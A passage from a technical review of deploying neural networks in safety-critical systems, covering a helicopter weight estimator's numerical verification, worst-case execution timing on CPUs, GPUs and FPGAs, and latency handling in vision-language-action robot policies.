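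With fewer bits, the two kinds of error become comparable in size. If an 8-bit fixed-point format covers torques from −64 to 64 newton-metres, its values are half a newton-metre apart. Given the elbow's stiffness, an error of that size moves the resting position by 0.07 degrees, a seventh of what the requirement allows. Rounding inside the network adds further error.

All these errors share one tolerance. In the robot example, the 0.25 m/s covers any difference between the speed the formula should give and the robot's actual speed, whatever the cause. If the 17-bit code used all of it, the motor would have to follow its commands perfectly. An engineer could instead reserve 0.24 m/s for the motor and generate code with an error below 0.01 m/s, which would take a few more bits.

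Even the full tolerance may be too small for a real drive. If the wheels turned 14% faster than commanded, the error would exceed 0.25 m/s at any speed above 1.8 m/s, and the proof would no longer apply. The method can describe errors that grow with speed, but someone has to know that the drive behaves this way.

Rounding errors are easier to bound than the other errors because Daisy can calculate a limit for all inputs from the code alone. Limits for a sensor or motor have to come from measurements and can change as the parts wear. Daisy's limit is guaranteed only if the machine performs the same operations in the same formats as the code it analysed, which on an ordinary processor also depends on the compiler's settings.

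## Putting a trained model on a certifiable computer

Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, examined whether their helicopter weight estimator still computes the same thing after being compiled for an aircraft processor. They documented its development from requirements to finished program.

A good weight estimate helps a terrain warning system, because a heavier helicopter climbs more slowly. It also helps engineers work out how much life the mechanical parts have left. The network's input is 350 numbers, 14 flight parameters at each of 25 time steps. The software first uses each sensor's range to scale its parameter to between 0 and 1. Otherwise altitude, which goes up to 6,000 metres, would influence the training more than speed, which goes up to 90 metres per second. The output also lies between 0 and 1, where 0 is the weight of the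 empty helicopter with its crew and 1 is the maximum takeoff weight.

### Requirements for a learned function

Engineers trace every line of conventional aircraft software to a requirement. This doesn't work for learned software, as Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021). Nobody can describe how a runway may look in every light and weather, and no single weight in a trained network implements a particular requirement. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Durand, Dubois and Moss therefore propose judging a network by its measured performance, much as engineers qualify hardware.

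Valot and colleagues likewise set statistical requirements for the estimator. They limit the average error to 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. A network that always returned a typical weight might come close to meeting that limit, so they also require R², the share of the variation in weight that the estimates account for, to be above 80%. On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% and R² was 84.9%.

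Those figures describe only the test samples. The number of samples needed to extend them to the whole operating range, to within 5% and with 99% probability, follows from how much an average varies by chance. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the average of n of them lies within 2.576σ/√n of the true average in about 99% of samples. Setting this below 5% of the average error and solving for n gives

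n > (2.576σ / (0.05 × average error))²

The team calculated that it needed more than 1,811 samples, so 2,110 were enough. Halving the width of the interval would require four times as many.

This formula assumes a normal distribution, so the team also ran a check that doesn't, called bootstrapping. It draws new sets of errors at random from the measured ones, allowing repeats. After 10,000 draws, the 99% limits were an average error below 2% and an R² above 82.8%. The requirements were an average error of at most 3.15% and an R² of at least 76%.

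Both calculations assume that future takeoffs resemble the test samples and that the samples are independent. Many records from the same helicopter would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A separate check marks the estimate as invalid when the flight parameters leave the specified operating domain. In the companion paper *Towards Learning Assurance for In-Flight Machine Learning-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Mechouche, Valot and Fabre describe how to define such a domain by condensing the sensor records into fewer numbers and setting limits on those.

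The remaining requirements concern the computation. If every input changes by the smallest step the number format can represent, the output must change by less than 0.001. For a helicopter whose maximum weight is 2,000 kg more than its empty weight, a change of 0.001 would be 2 kg. No value inside the network may leave the range specified for it, and the whole calculation must take less than 1 millisecond.

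### Replacing curves with clamps

The estimator is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the time steps in order and keeps a memory of what it has read. At each step it updates the memory c and produces an output h:

new c = f × old c + i × g
h = o × φ(new c)

Here g is new information, calculated from the current flight parameters and the previous h. The gates f, i and o determine how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on. In the original design, each gate used a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Both g and φ used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

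The sigmoid needs an exponential, which takes a processor much longer than a multiplication. ReLU's output has no upper limit, and because h feeds into the next step, values can grow. If the weights doubled h at every step and the gates let it through, a value of 1 at the first step would be about 17 million at the last, too large for a 16-bit integer, which can represent only 65,536 different values.

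Valot and colleagues replaced all these functions with a clamp, which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The memory can then grow by at most 1 per step, so it can't exceed 25 after 25 steps, and h always lies between 0 and 1. They used interval bound propagation to calculate the range of every layer and show that it fits the number format for all permitted inputs. The evidence for numerical stability is weaker, because the requirement applies to every input but the team checked it statistically on samples. The 32-bit floating-point and 16-bit integer versions both passed that check.

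Clamps also remove a source of disagreement between computers. The floating-point standard IEEE-754 defines addition and multiplication exactly, but leaves functions such as exponentials and sines to software libraries. Monniaux (2008), in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, reports an extreme case in which two common systems computed the same sine and got answers 11.5% apart. A clamp only compares numbers, so it introduces no rounding.

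The drawback of this co-design is that clamping changes the function the network computes. If the network no longer meets the accuracy requirement, its developers have to train it further. The last layer is also clamped, which keeps the output within its specified range. An overloaded helicopter would therefore appear to be exactly at its maximum weight, so the estimator could not serve as an overload alarm without a wider output range.

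### Matching the trained network bit for bit

Valot and colleagues measured accuracy on the trained network, not on the aircraft processor. To apply that result to the processor, they required bit-accurate replication, meaning that the deployed model must return the same output as the trained one, bit for bit. They compared the two models' outputs on the test samples in nine configurations.

| Processor | Compiler | Number format | Identical output |
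|---|---|---|---|
| NXP T1042, 900 MHz | CompCert, optimised for size | 16-bit integer | Yes |
| | | 32-bit floating point | Yes |
| | CompCert, optimised for speed | 16-bit integer | Yes |
| | | 32-bit floating point | Yes |
| | Diab | 16-bit integer | Yes |
| | | 32-bit floating point | No |
| | Diab, strict setting | 32-bit floating point | Yes |
| Texas Instruments TMS570, 300 MHz | Texas Instruments | 16-bit integer | Yes |
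| | | 32-bit floating point, in pairs | Yes |

The one failure came from fused multiply-add, a processor instruction that calculates a × b + c in a single step. A processor without it rounds the product and then rounds the sum, but the fused instruction rounds only at the end. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, the two methods give different results for 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. Rounding it to 1.51 before subtracting gives 0, while the fused instruction gives the exact answer, 0.0029.

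The failed configuration thus used the more accurate arithmetic. It failed because it rounded differently from the trained network, and the accuracy results were for that network. Using Diab's strict setting, which turns off fusing, made the outputs match again.

The source code does not show whether a compiler will fuse. On PowerPC, the processor family that includes the T1042, Monniaux found that the widely used compiler GCC fused a piece of code with optimisation on but not with it off. Intel (2026) documents a compiler that fuses unless the user selects strict floating-point arithmetic. Moving to a new processor can also introduce fusing. In *Concerns regarding the -ffp-contract=fast default* (2023), Weimer reported that several Linux packages failed their own tests when he rebuilt them for processors that have the instruction. CompCert matched in all four configurations, as expected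 of a compiler proven to preserve the behaviour of the source code.

Integers avoid this problem because their additions are exact. However, a 16-bit integer network can't match a 32-bit floating-point network bit for bit, so the reference for those rows presumably used 16-bit integers too.

A match on the test samples doesn't prove a match on all inputs, but it is strong evidence, since every sample involves thousands of multiplications and a difference in rounding would probably show up somewhere. The tests could still miss rare cases. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that some processors replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero and others don't. They trained a language model so that anyone can repeat each training step bit for bit on several kinds of processor. To do this, they had to treat those tiny numbers the same way on every processor, disable fusing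 and add up every sum in a fixed order, which slowed the calculations.

### Allowing a margin instead

Engineers can also let the deployed network differ slightly from the trained one and calculate how large a difference the requirements allow. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) does this for an earlier version of the estimator. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimator's average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07. If no output changes by more than 0.017, the average error can't rise by more than that, so it stays within the limit. The paper calculates such a margin for each accuracy measure and uses the smallest, 0.008 for R², as the overall margin.

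They then ran the network in different formats on 4,288 samples and recorded the largest difference from the trained network.

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (32-bit floating point cut to 16 bits) | 0.02 | No |
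| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

With 32-bit numbers, the difference was about 10,000 times smaller than the margin. Fused multiply-add would probably cause differences of a similar size, so the failed Diab configuration would almost certainly have passed under this rule.

The margin lets engineers use faster instructions and numbers with fewer bits. However, the trained network has to exceed its accuracy requirements by enough to cover the margin, and someone has to show that the deployed network stays within it. The 2025 paper showed this only for the samples it tried and leaves a proof for all inputs to future work. Bit-accurate replication needs no margin and is easier to check, since two outputs are either identical or not. It seems the better choice for a small network on a simple processor, but it is harder to justify on hardware that gets its speed from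 fusing and reordering operations.

### Weights as controlled data

The estimator's algorithm will probably change less often than its weights, which change with each retraining, so Valot and colleagues keep the two separate. They modelled the algorithm in Scade, a design tool whose code generator has been qualified, so engineers don't have to test the generated code piece by piece. The weights are a parameter data item, the aviation software standard DO-178C's term for data that influence a program's behaviour without changing its executable code.

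The separation works only if the code can handle any weights it may receive. If a neuron's inputs are between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of its weights add up to 3, its weighted sum must be between −3 and 3. Limiting the size of the weights therefore also limits the values inside the network. The team set the limit at the size the weights had before training, reasoning that training tends to keep their overall size about the same or reduce it. A retrained network within the limit can use the same code and number formats.

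The new weights must still reach the aircraft unchanged. Writing them in ordinary decimal notation could round them, so the team copies the exact bits. Some processors store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the training computer, and the conversion has to allow for that. A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, lets the aircraft computer detect a corrupted file at startup.

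Retraining can change the model's behaviour even when the code stays the same. Each retrained model therefore needs new tests of accuracy, stability and replication, but engineers don't have to review and test the program again.

### ONNX and SONNX

The training software and the aircraft software also need a common description of the network. Valot and colleagues used ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a popular file format that lists a network's operations, connections and weights. In a 2025 paper, they distinguish four levels of detail in describing a network: the mathematics, the number formats, the order of the operations and the way the hardware carries them out. ONNX covers the mathematics, with some gaps. It names the number formats but doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for one. Two programs can therefore follow the same ONNX file and return different outputs.

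According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), ONNX still has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically precise definition of what a file computes. The format also keeps changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 versions of its set of operations, with 149 additions and 217 updates. Such changes are awkward for software on a helicopter, which may stay in service for decades. The estimator's developers used ONNX only to hand the network over. They then designed the algorithm again in Scade, compared it with the ONNX description by inspection and stored the weights as plain arrays. Redesigning and checking a network this way is manageable for one LSTM layer followed by one simple layer, but not for hundreds of layers.

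A working group that includes Airbus and ONERA is developing SONNX (Safe ONNX), a restricted version of ONNX with precise definitions. The group began in 2024, and Roy and colleagues report that it has not announced a release date. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, shows how the definitions could work. It describes each operation in words and in mathematics, proves that a program implements the mathematical description, and generates C code from that program.

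Valot, also a co-author of the SONNX proposal, and colleagues object that fixing the algorithm of every operation rules out optimisations for particular hardware and makes the code much slower. They add that few machine learning developers use the format. Critical Software, a company in the working group, suggests in its announcement *Dependable AI* that the verified code could serve as a reference for testing faster versions. But a version that fuses or reorders operations will often differ from the reference in the last digits, so the test would need a tolerance, such as the margin from the 2025 paper.

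Some optimisations are compatible with even strict definitions. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) extends NNEF, a rival format, to let engineers specify how to divide a network's work into parallel parts. The parallel program runs faster than a purely sequential one and keeps the same meaning. The objection therefore applies mainly to optimisations that change the rounding, which bit-accurate replication also excludes. For example, the estimator's developers had to turn off fused multiply-add to get their match with Diab.

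### The measured execution time

Valot and colleagues timed the network on both processors and concluded that meeting the 1-millisecond requirement was not a problem. The fastest version, compiled with CompCert, used 16-bit integers and ran on the T1042. These integers take half as much memory as 32-bit numbers, which helps when the weights don't fit in the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. When the weights do fit, the team considers 32-bit floating point the better compromise, because integers require engineers to choose a scale for the values and show that it is right.

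The measurements leave out the scaling of the inputs and the output, and they don't give an upper bound on execution time. The program itself should take nearly the same time on every run, since its loops have fixed lengths and its clamps take about as long whatever their result. But reading a weight takes longer when it isn't in the cache, and longer still when another processor core is using the memory. A certification project would have to include such delays in a worst-case execution time, which the team did not calculate for this study.

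## Guaranteeing that the computation finishes on time

In a control loop, a late result can be as harmful as a wrong one. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran the same image-recognition network on the general-purpose processor (CPU) and the graphics processor (GPU) of a small computer, the Jetson Orin Nano Super. Each result had to be ready within 100 milliseconds. With nothing else running, the CPU version took 14.5 milliseconds on average. Swami then loaded the computer with other calculations, memory use, disk writes and Bluetooth connections. The CPU version's average time rose to 104 milliseconds, and one result in a hundred took 165 milliseconds or more. Its outputs didn't change, so an accuracy test would not have detected the problem. Under the same load, the GPU version delivered 99% of its results within 11 milliseconds.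 The two versions used different software and number formats, so the experiment doesn't show that the GPU alone made the difference.

### What a delay costs

Engineers express the effect of a delay in degrees of phase. If a joint swings back and forth f times a second, it completes f × τ swings during a delay of τ seconds. A full swing counts as 360 degrees, so the correction trails the motion by

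360·f·τ degrees

At 5 Hz, a swing takes 200 milliseconds. A delay of 20 milliseconds is a tenth of that and costs 36 degrees.

Whether a loop can tolerate 36 degrees of additional lag depends on its phase margin. Every such loop has a crossover frequency, at which a disturbance returns from one trip around the loop the same size as it started. The correction is supposed to oppose the disturbance, but lag in the motor, the sensor and the computer delays it. If the lag reaches 180 degrees at the crossover frequency, the correction reinforces the disturbance just enough to keep the oscillation going. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can tolerate at that frequency before this happens.

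Designers often aim for a phase margin of 45 to 60 degrees. Suppose an arm has a crossover frequency of 5 Hz and a margin of 50 degrees, calculated without any computing delay. A delay of 20 milliseconds reduces the margin to 14 degrees, so the arm overshoots and takes a long time to settle. A delay of 28 milliseconds removes the whole margin, and the arm oscillates. Faster machines tolerate less delay. At a crossover frequency of 50 Hz, a delay of 2 milliseconds removes 36 degrees.

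The computer also adds an average delay of half a control period by holding each command until the next one. For the industrial arm that updates 125 times a second, this is 4 milliseconds, or 7 degrees of phase lag at 5 Hz.

If engineers know the longest delay in advance, they can design for it, usually by accepting a slower response.

### Calculating the longest execution time

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is an upper bound on how long it can take on a given processor, whatever its input. *LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) presents an open-source tool that uses the standard method to calculate such bounds for two inexpensive chips.

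The tool divides the program into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor can enter only at the beginning and leave only at the end. It then builds a graph showing which block can follow which. Every loop needs a maximum number of passes, since a loop without a limit could run forever. The tool calculates the longest time each block can take on the chip, then looks for the slowest path through the graph. Listing all the paths would take too long, so the tool treats the number of times the program goes from one block to another as an unknown. The program must enter and leave each block the same number of times, and no loop may exceed its limit. A solver finds the largest total time possible within these constraints.

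Most of the difficulty comes from the processor. On one of the two chips, the ESP32-C6, an addition takes 1 cycle and a load from internal memory takes 3, but fetching an instruction that isn't in the cache takes 347. A loop that adds up a neuron's 256 weighted inputs takes 11 cycles per pass, for two loads, a multiplication, two additions and a jump back to the start. If the loop's code stays in the cache after the first pass, the neuron takes about 3,200 cycles, or 20 microseconds at 160 MHz. If the analysis can't rule out a cache miss on every pass, the bound is about 92,000 cycles, 29 times as long.

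To avoid such bounds, the tool works out which instructions must be in the cache at each point, whichever path the program took to get there. It treats the first pass through a loop separately, because most misses happen then.

Hölscher and colleagues compared their bounds with measurements on the chips. Multiplying two small matrices took 99,815 cycles on the ESP32-C6, and the bound was 143,211, or 43% higher. A sorting program took 3,232 cycles, and its bound was almost 1.2 million. Each program ran with only one input, so another input may need some of the extra time. A designer has to reserve the rest even though the program will never use it.

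Both chips have simple timing. Faster processors work on several instructions at once and predict which way a branch will go, so the time an instruction takes depends on what ran before it. A timing analysis has to track this history or assume the worst case.

### Four cores and one memory

Adding processor cores introduces interference, the delay that one program causes another by using the same memory, bus or processor. A time bound for a program running alone doesn't include this delay.

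*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) examines how much several cores can help. ACETONE turns a trained network into simple C code meant to be certified for use on aircraft. The extension gives each core a fixed list of layers to compute. The cores exchange results through shared memory, and each waits until the data it needs has arrived.

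The test network resembled GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network in which some stages split into four independent branches. The bound was 29.0 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four, only 8% lower. Two large layers before the first split account for 83% of the single-core bound, and the extension doesn't divide a layer among cores. The bound for the part with branches fell by 46%.

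When Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran the code on a real four-core chip, the whole network again became 8% faster, but the part with branches became only 31% faster. They attribute the difference to the fact that a core can't write a new message until another core has read the previous one.

The matching figures of 8% are weak evidence that the bounds are right, because both mainly reflect how much of the work stays sequential. The analysis tool, OTAWA, had no model of the test chip, a Texas Instruments Keystone II, so the bounds were calculated for a much simpler processor. They can be used to roughly estimate the gain from running branches in parallel, but not to prove that the network meets a deadline on the Keystone.

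The calculation accounted for interference, a central concern of aviation guidance on multicore processors, only by adding a margin to every bound. The measurements suggest that this margin would be hard to choose. Each of the four cores loads the input image itself, and this step took 3.4 times as long as on a single core. One of the branch layers slowed by 21%, while most layers changed by less than 10%. A margin large enough for the input step would be far too large for the others. The input step is such a small part of the total that its slowdown hardly matters here, but a program that mostly moves data could slow down much more.

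### Graphics processors

A GPU runs thousands of threads in groups called warps, usually of 32 threads each. While one warp waits for memory, another computes. This makes GPUs fast but also makes their timing hard to predict. In *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation*, Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025) call static timing guarantees for GPUs an open problem, partly because manufacturers don't disclose how the chips work.

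They solve part of this problem. Suppose four warps each compute for 10 cycles, wait 200 cycles for memory and compute for another 10. Alone, a warp takes 220 cycles. In the worst case, it also has to wait while the other three compute, which adds 3 × 20 cycles and gives a bound of 280. All four actually finish in 250 cycles, because much of the computing happens while other warps wait for memory. With a realistic memory delay, their bounds on 583 runs of benchmark programs were 12 to 15% too high on average and 40% at most. However, they used a simulated GPU with one active core, no data cache and no interference in memory. They also took each program's path from a simulated run, since no method yet exists for finding the slowest path.

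Other researchers try to make the GPU's timing steadier without calculating a bound. Normally, the CPU detects that a camera image has arrived, starts the GPU's work, waits for it to finish and passes on the result. The operating system's other work can delay each step. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) start a loop on the GPU once and leave it running. The network card writes images directly into the GPU's memory, and a small program on the GPU checks for new ones.

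In a system that shows camera images on a screen, running the loop on the GPU cut the longest delay from 18.8 to 13.4 milliseconds and the difference between the longest and shortest delays from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds. The benefit was much larger when other programs kept the CPU busy. When the CPU started each run, one image-recognition network normally took 0.83 milliseconds, but one run took about 98 milliseconds, even though the program starting it had a CPU core to itself. With the loop on the GPU, the run time of each of the five networks tested varied by less than 0.1 milliseconds.

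To keep the timing this steady, designers have to fix the GPU's clock speed, reserve memory in advance and give each loop its own share of the GPU. They give up short bursts of higher speed and can't lend idle capacity to other programs. Loops on the same GPU can still delay each other through its cache and memory, which Sinha and colleagues don't control.

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested how well such shares protect a network from others running on the same GPU. They found the highest rate at which a network running alone met every deadline, then started a second network alongside it. On the A100, a large data-centre GPU, a hardware feature called MIG divides both the computing units and the memory. MIG prevented nearly all missed deadlines for a medium-sized network, but some remained for a large one.

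The Jetson Orin Nano has no MIG, so Martín and colleagues used Green Contexts, which divide only the computing units. This failed because two networks running together drew about 20 watts, the most the board allows, and the GPU cut its clock speed to about half. On a larger Jetson with more power available, the same division worked almost as well as MIG. Two programs that share no computing units can therefore still slow each other down because they share a power limit.

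Dividing the GPU also delays each result. On the Orin Nano, one network could reliably process 58 images a second with the whole GPU and 35 with half of it. Two halves together process more images than the undivided GPU, but the time allowed for each image rises from 17 to 29 milliseconds. In a control loop with a crossover frequency of 5 Hz, the extra delay adds 20 degrees of phase lag.

### Programmable circuits and predictable processors

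On an FPGA, designers can build a circuit that takes the same number of steps for every input. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) does this for part of a system that maps the occupied space around a car using six cameras. The paper first compares how steadily different processors run a standard image-recognition network, using 100,000 frames for each run.

| Processor | Slowest frame compared with the median, worst run |
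|---|---|
| AMD KR260 (FPGA), one network run per frame | 1.5 times |
| AMD KR260 (FPGA), six network runs per frame | 2.0 times |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 2.75 times |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX | 4.4 times |
| NVIDIA L4 | 23.6 times |

The comparison isn't quite fair, as Que and colleagues acknowledge. The FPGA board ran nothing else, while the data-centre GPUs were in shared machines, and some processors used different number formats. On the Jetson, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 4.4 depending on the power setting and the run, so a carefully configured GPU might do much better than those in the table.

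The choice of network also affects how much the computation time varies. On one GPU, the standard deviation of the time per frame was 27.5% of the mean for a network whose workload depends on the scene, and 1.1% for one that always does the same number of calculations. Que and colleagues therefore chose a mapping network with a fixed workload over more accurate ones.

The timing evidence has three layers. Two operations run on custom circuits with a fixed number of steps, and their calculations take at most 11.6 milliseconds per frame. Everything else has only measured times, including fetching the data for those circuits. One of the circuits calculates for 4.7 milliseconds but typically takes 52.5 because of memory access, and it took up to 88.7 when other programs saturated the memory. The last layer is a watchdog, a program that sends out the previous map, marked as old, if a new one isn't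 ready in time.

To test the watchdog with a deadline of 100 milliseconds, Que and colleagues replaced the mapping network with six runs of the standard one. Without the watchdog, between 0.027% and 0.152% of frames were late, or one every one to six minutes at ten frames a second. With it, all 300,000 frames produced an output within 110.2 milliseconds. The full mapping system is far too slow for this deadline because it takes about 1.3 seconds per frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres in that time. An A100 runs the same mapping network in about 34 milliseconds, but the FPGA board never drew more than 9 watts.

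Designers can also build an entire processor around predictable timing. In *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025), each core has its own private memory. A separate management core copies data in and out on a schedule fixed before the program runs, so the cores can't interfere with one another. Only the large external memory has variable timing, and the schedule has to allow for its slowest response.

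This works only for networks that move data the same way for every input, and it is slow so far. On an FPGA prototype with eight cores, multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes 4.33 seconds. At that rate, the network in Swami's experiment, which needs about 300 million multiplications, would take over a second, compared with about 11 milliseconds on the Jetson's GPU. Doubling the cores to 16 didn't help, because the more crowded circuit had to run at a lower clock speed. A manufactured chip would be faster than the prototype, but Kirschner and colleagues haven't yet run a whole network on the design.

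### Is a long measured record enough?

Sinha and colleagues use measurements to argue for GPU-resident execution. Que and colleagues object that engineers can measure a GPU's delay but can't bound it. Jeanmougin and colleagues point out that certifying critical aircraft systems has traditionally required static guarantees.

Measurements reflect every part of the actual chip, even those the manufacturer keeps secret, but they support only modest claims. If none of 100,000 independent frames is late, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100,000 will be late in future. At ten frames a second, that still allows about one late frame an hour. To show with the same confidence that late frames occur less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers would need about 3,000 hours without one.

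Even this assumes that conditions stay the same. On the FPGA board, 0.07% of frames were late after a fresh start, but 0.67% were late when the board had already been doing other work. In the ACETONE measurements, one layer took twice as long in one of ten runs as in the other nine, a difference that a shorter test could easily have missed.

Calculated bounds cover every input, but only if the model of the processor is right. Hölscher and colleagues built their model from measurements and warn that an error in it would affect every bound without anyone noticing. On their second chip, the tool couldn't analyse certain library routines, so they added measured times for those. The tool marked the eight affected bounds as unsound, and five of them were too low, one by a factor of almost 1,800.

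*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) proposes a compromise for a radar system that estimates people's posture. A formula bounds the running time using the fixed number of passes through each loop and the worst-case time per step measured on the processor. The bound doesn't depend on test inputs, but it still relies on the measured times and holds only if the program has a single thread, the processor's clock speed is fixed and other programs can't interfere.

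A calculated bound is most justified where one late result can cause harm and nothing else would prevent it. A record of measured times can be enough for a GPU if a simpler component with a proven bound detects late results and can make the machine safe. FALCON's watchdog only partly meets these conditions. It was up to 10.2 milliseconds late because it ran as an ordinary program. It also responds to a late result by reusing an old map, which is less safe than braking because the map doesn't show a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

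On the positioning stage, a microcontroller can apply the stopping-distance rule while a GPU computes where the stage should go. If the rule takes 50 integer instructions on an ESP32-C6 and every one misses the cache, it still finishes in just over a tenth of a millisecond, provided nothing interrupts it. The cycle time T in the safety proof then depends only on the microcontroller, and if the GPU's output is late, the stage brakes. This design requires an extra processor and causes some unnecessary stops. Large robot policies need a separate fast controller anyway, because they take longer than one control period to run even when everything works.

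## Robot policies that compute more slowly than the robot moves

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Most developers start with a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text, then add an action head, a smaller network that they train on recorded robot demonstrations. A VLA takes several control periods to compute new joint targets, and the robot and the objects around it may have moved by the time the targets arrive.

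### Why the computation takes so long

The usual action head starts with random numbers and refines them into motions over several steps. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *vla.cpp*, approximate the total time as

L = P + T·E

where P is the time to process the images and the instruction once, T is the number of refinement steps and E is the time per step. For GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, they measured about 32.6 milliseconds of fixed work on an inexpensive graphics card, plus 5.8 milliseconds per step. A robot that takes 50 commands a second has a control period of 20 milliseconds, so even one refinement step would make the computation almost twice as long as the period.

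Cutting steps also changes the result. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that its policy took 262 milliseconds per request with ten steps and 154 with two, and that the motions differed. It gives success rates only for ten steps.

Developers accept long computations because larger models can perform better. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a policy on a 552-billion-parameter model, over a thousand times the size of SmolVLA. The policy plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, while a policy built on a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded in 4 of 10. Only part of the large model runs for each input, so in simulation it took 216 milliseconds on four data-centre GPUs, less than twice as long as the smaller model. On the real robot, each request took 384 milliseconds, or 19 control periods at 50 commands a second.

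### Action chunks and the delay in control steps

To keep the robot moving, a VLA returns an action chunk, a sequence of future commands. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 lasts one second. The robot usually executes only part of a chunk before switching to a newer one.

In synchronous execution, the robot stops while the policy computes the next chunk. In asynchronous execution, it keeps following the old chunk in the meantime. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, express the resulting delay in whole control steps:

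d = floor(inference time / control period)

Their mobile robot sent its images over a wired network to a separate computer. The model took 97 milliseconds, the network 21, resizing the images 11 and everything else 10, for a total of 139. With a control period of 20 milliseconds, the delay d is 6 control periods, rounded down. When a new chunk arrives, the times for its first six commands have passed, so the robot has to skip them. The total also varied by about 7 milliseconds from one request to the next. A total of 140 milliseconds would make d 7, so d probably switches often between 6 and 7.

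Suppose the robot starts a new computation every 25 commands, or half a second. The images behind each command are then between 0.14 and 0.64 seconds old when the robot executes it. If someone moves the charger's socket, the robot's reaction time depends on when in the cycle the socket moves. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculate the average reaction time for asynchronous execution as the inference time plus half the interval between computations, which in this example is 139 + 250 = 389 milliseconds. With synchronous execution the average is 459 milliseconds, because the pause lengthens the interval. Asynchronous execution removes the pauses but shortens the average reaction time by only 70 milliseconds.

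Starting a computation every 7 commands would cut the average to 209 milliseconds. But the robot would then switch chunks about seven times a second, and each switch can cause a jump.

### Real-time chunking

Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and its target. The old chunk moves the gripper round the left of the mug, and the new one moves it round the right. Switching between them jerks the arm sideways. Averaging them, a method called temporal ensembling, can send the arm straight into the mug.

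Black and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence developed real-time chunking to make each new chunk continue the old one. With 50 commands per chunk, a new computation every 25 commands and a delay of 6 commands, the old chunk has 25 commands left when the computation starts. The robot will execute the first 6 of these while it waits, so the algorithm freezes them in the new chunk. It pulls the new chunk's next 19 commands towards the old ones, with a strength that falls to zero, and leaves the last 25 free. At each refinement step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old commands and corrects the refinement accordingly. Image software uses the same technique, called inpainting, to fill in a missing part of a picture.

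The method needs no retraining, but it lengthened the model's computation from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black and colleagues also had to cap the strength of the correction, because with only five refinement steps, a strong correction made the commands diverge.

They tested it with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on two-armed robots. The six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a batch of laundry and putting dishes in a sink. They ran each method 10 times per task at each delay it could run with, for a total of 480 trials. The score was the share of the task completed, divided by the time taken.

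Real-time chunking had the best average score at every delay. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, which raised d to about 11 and 16, did not lower its score, while synchronous execution's score fell steadily. Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner, even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the synchronous times, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes. The advantage was large on the candle task, the only one that allowed no second attempt.

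Both versions of temporal ensembling worked without added delay. With the same policy and only 100 milliseconds of delay added, both made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop, a safety function that halts the arm.

### Jumps, old images and commands that nobody corrects

Real-time chunking deals mainly with the jumps between chunks. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) distinguishes these jumps from two other failures: the policy may work from outdated observations, and the robot can't correct the commands in a chunk once it has started executing them. Researchers have developed different remedies for each failure.

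*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses the outdated observations. The commands the robot will execute during the computation are already set, so the method adds up those movements and gives the policy the arm's future position instead of its present one, though the images remain old. In a ping-pong test with π0.5 on a laptop, the robot returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none with synchronous execution, plain asynchronous execution or real-time chunking.

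A method called A2C2 adds a small network that runs at every control step and uses the latest image to correct the next command in the chunk. This network takes about 7 milliseconds on the graphics card Agouzoul used, so it fits within a 20-millisecond period.

Agouzoul compared these methods in simulation, along with a version of real-time chunking that trains the policy to continue a frozen chunk. The table gives approximate success rates for SmolVLA on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks.

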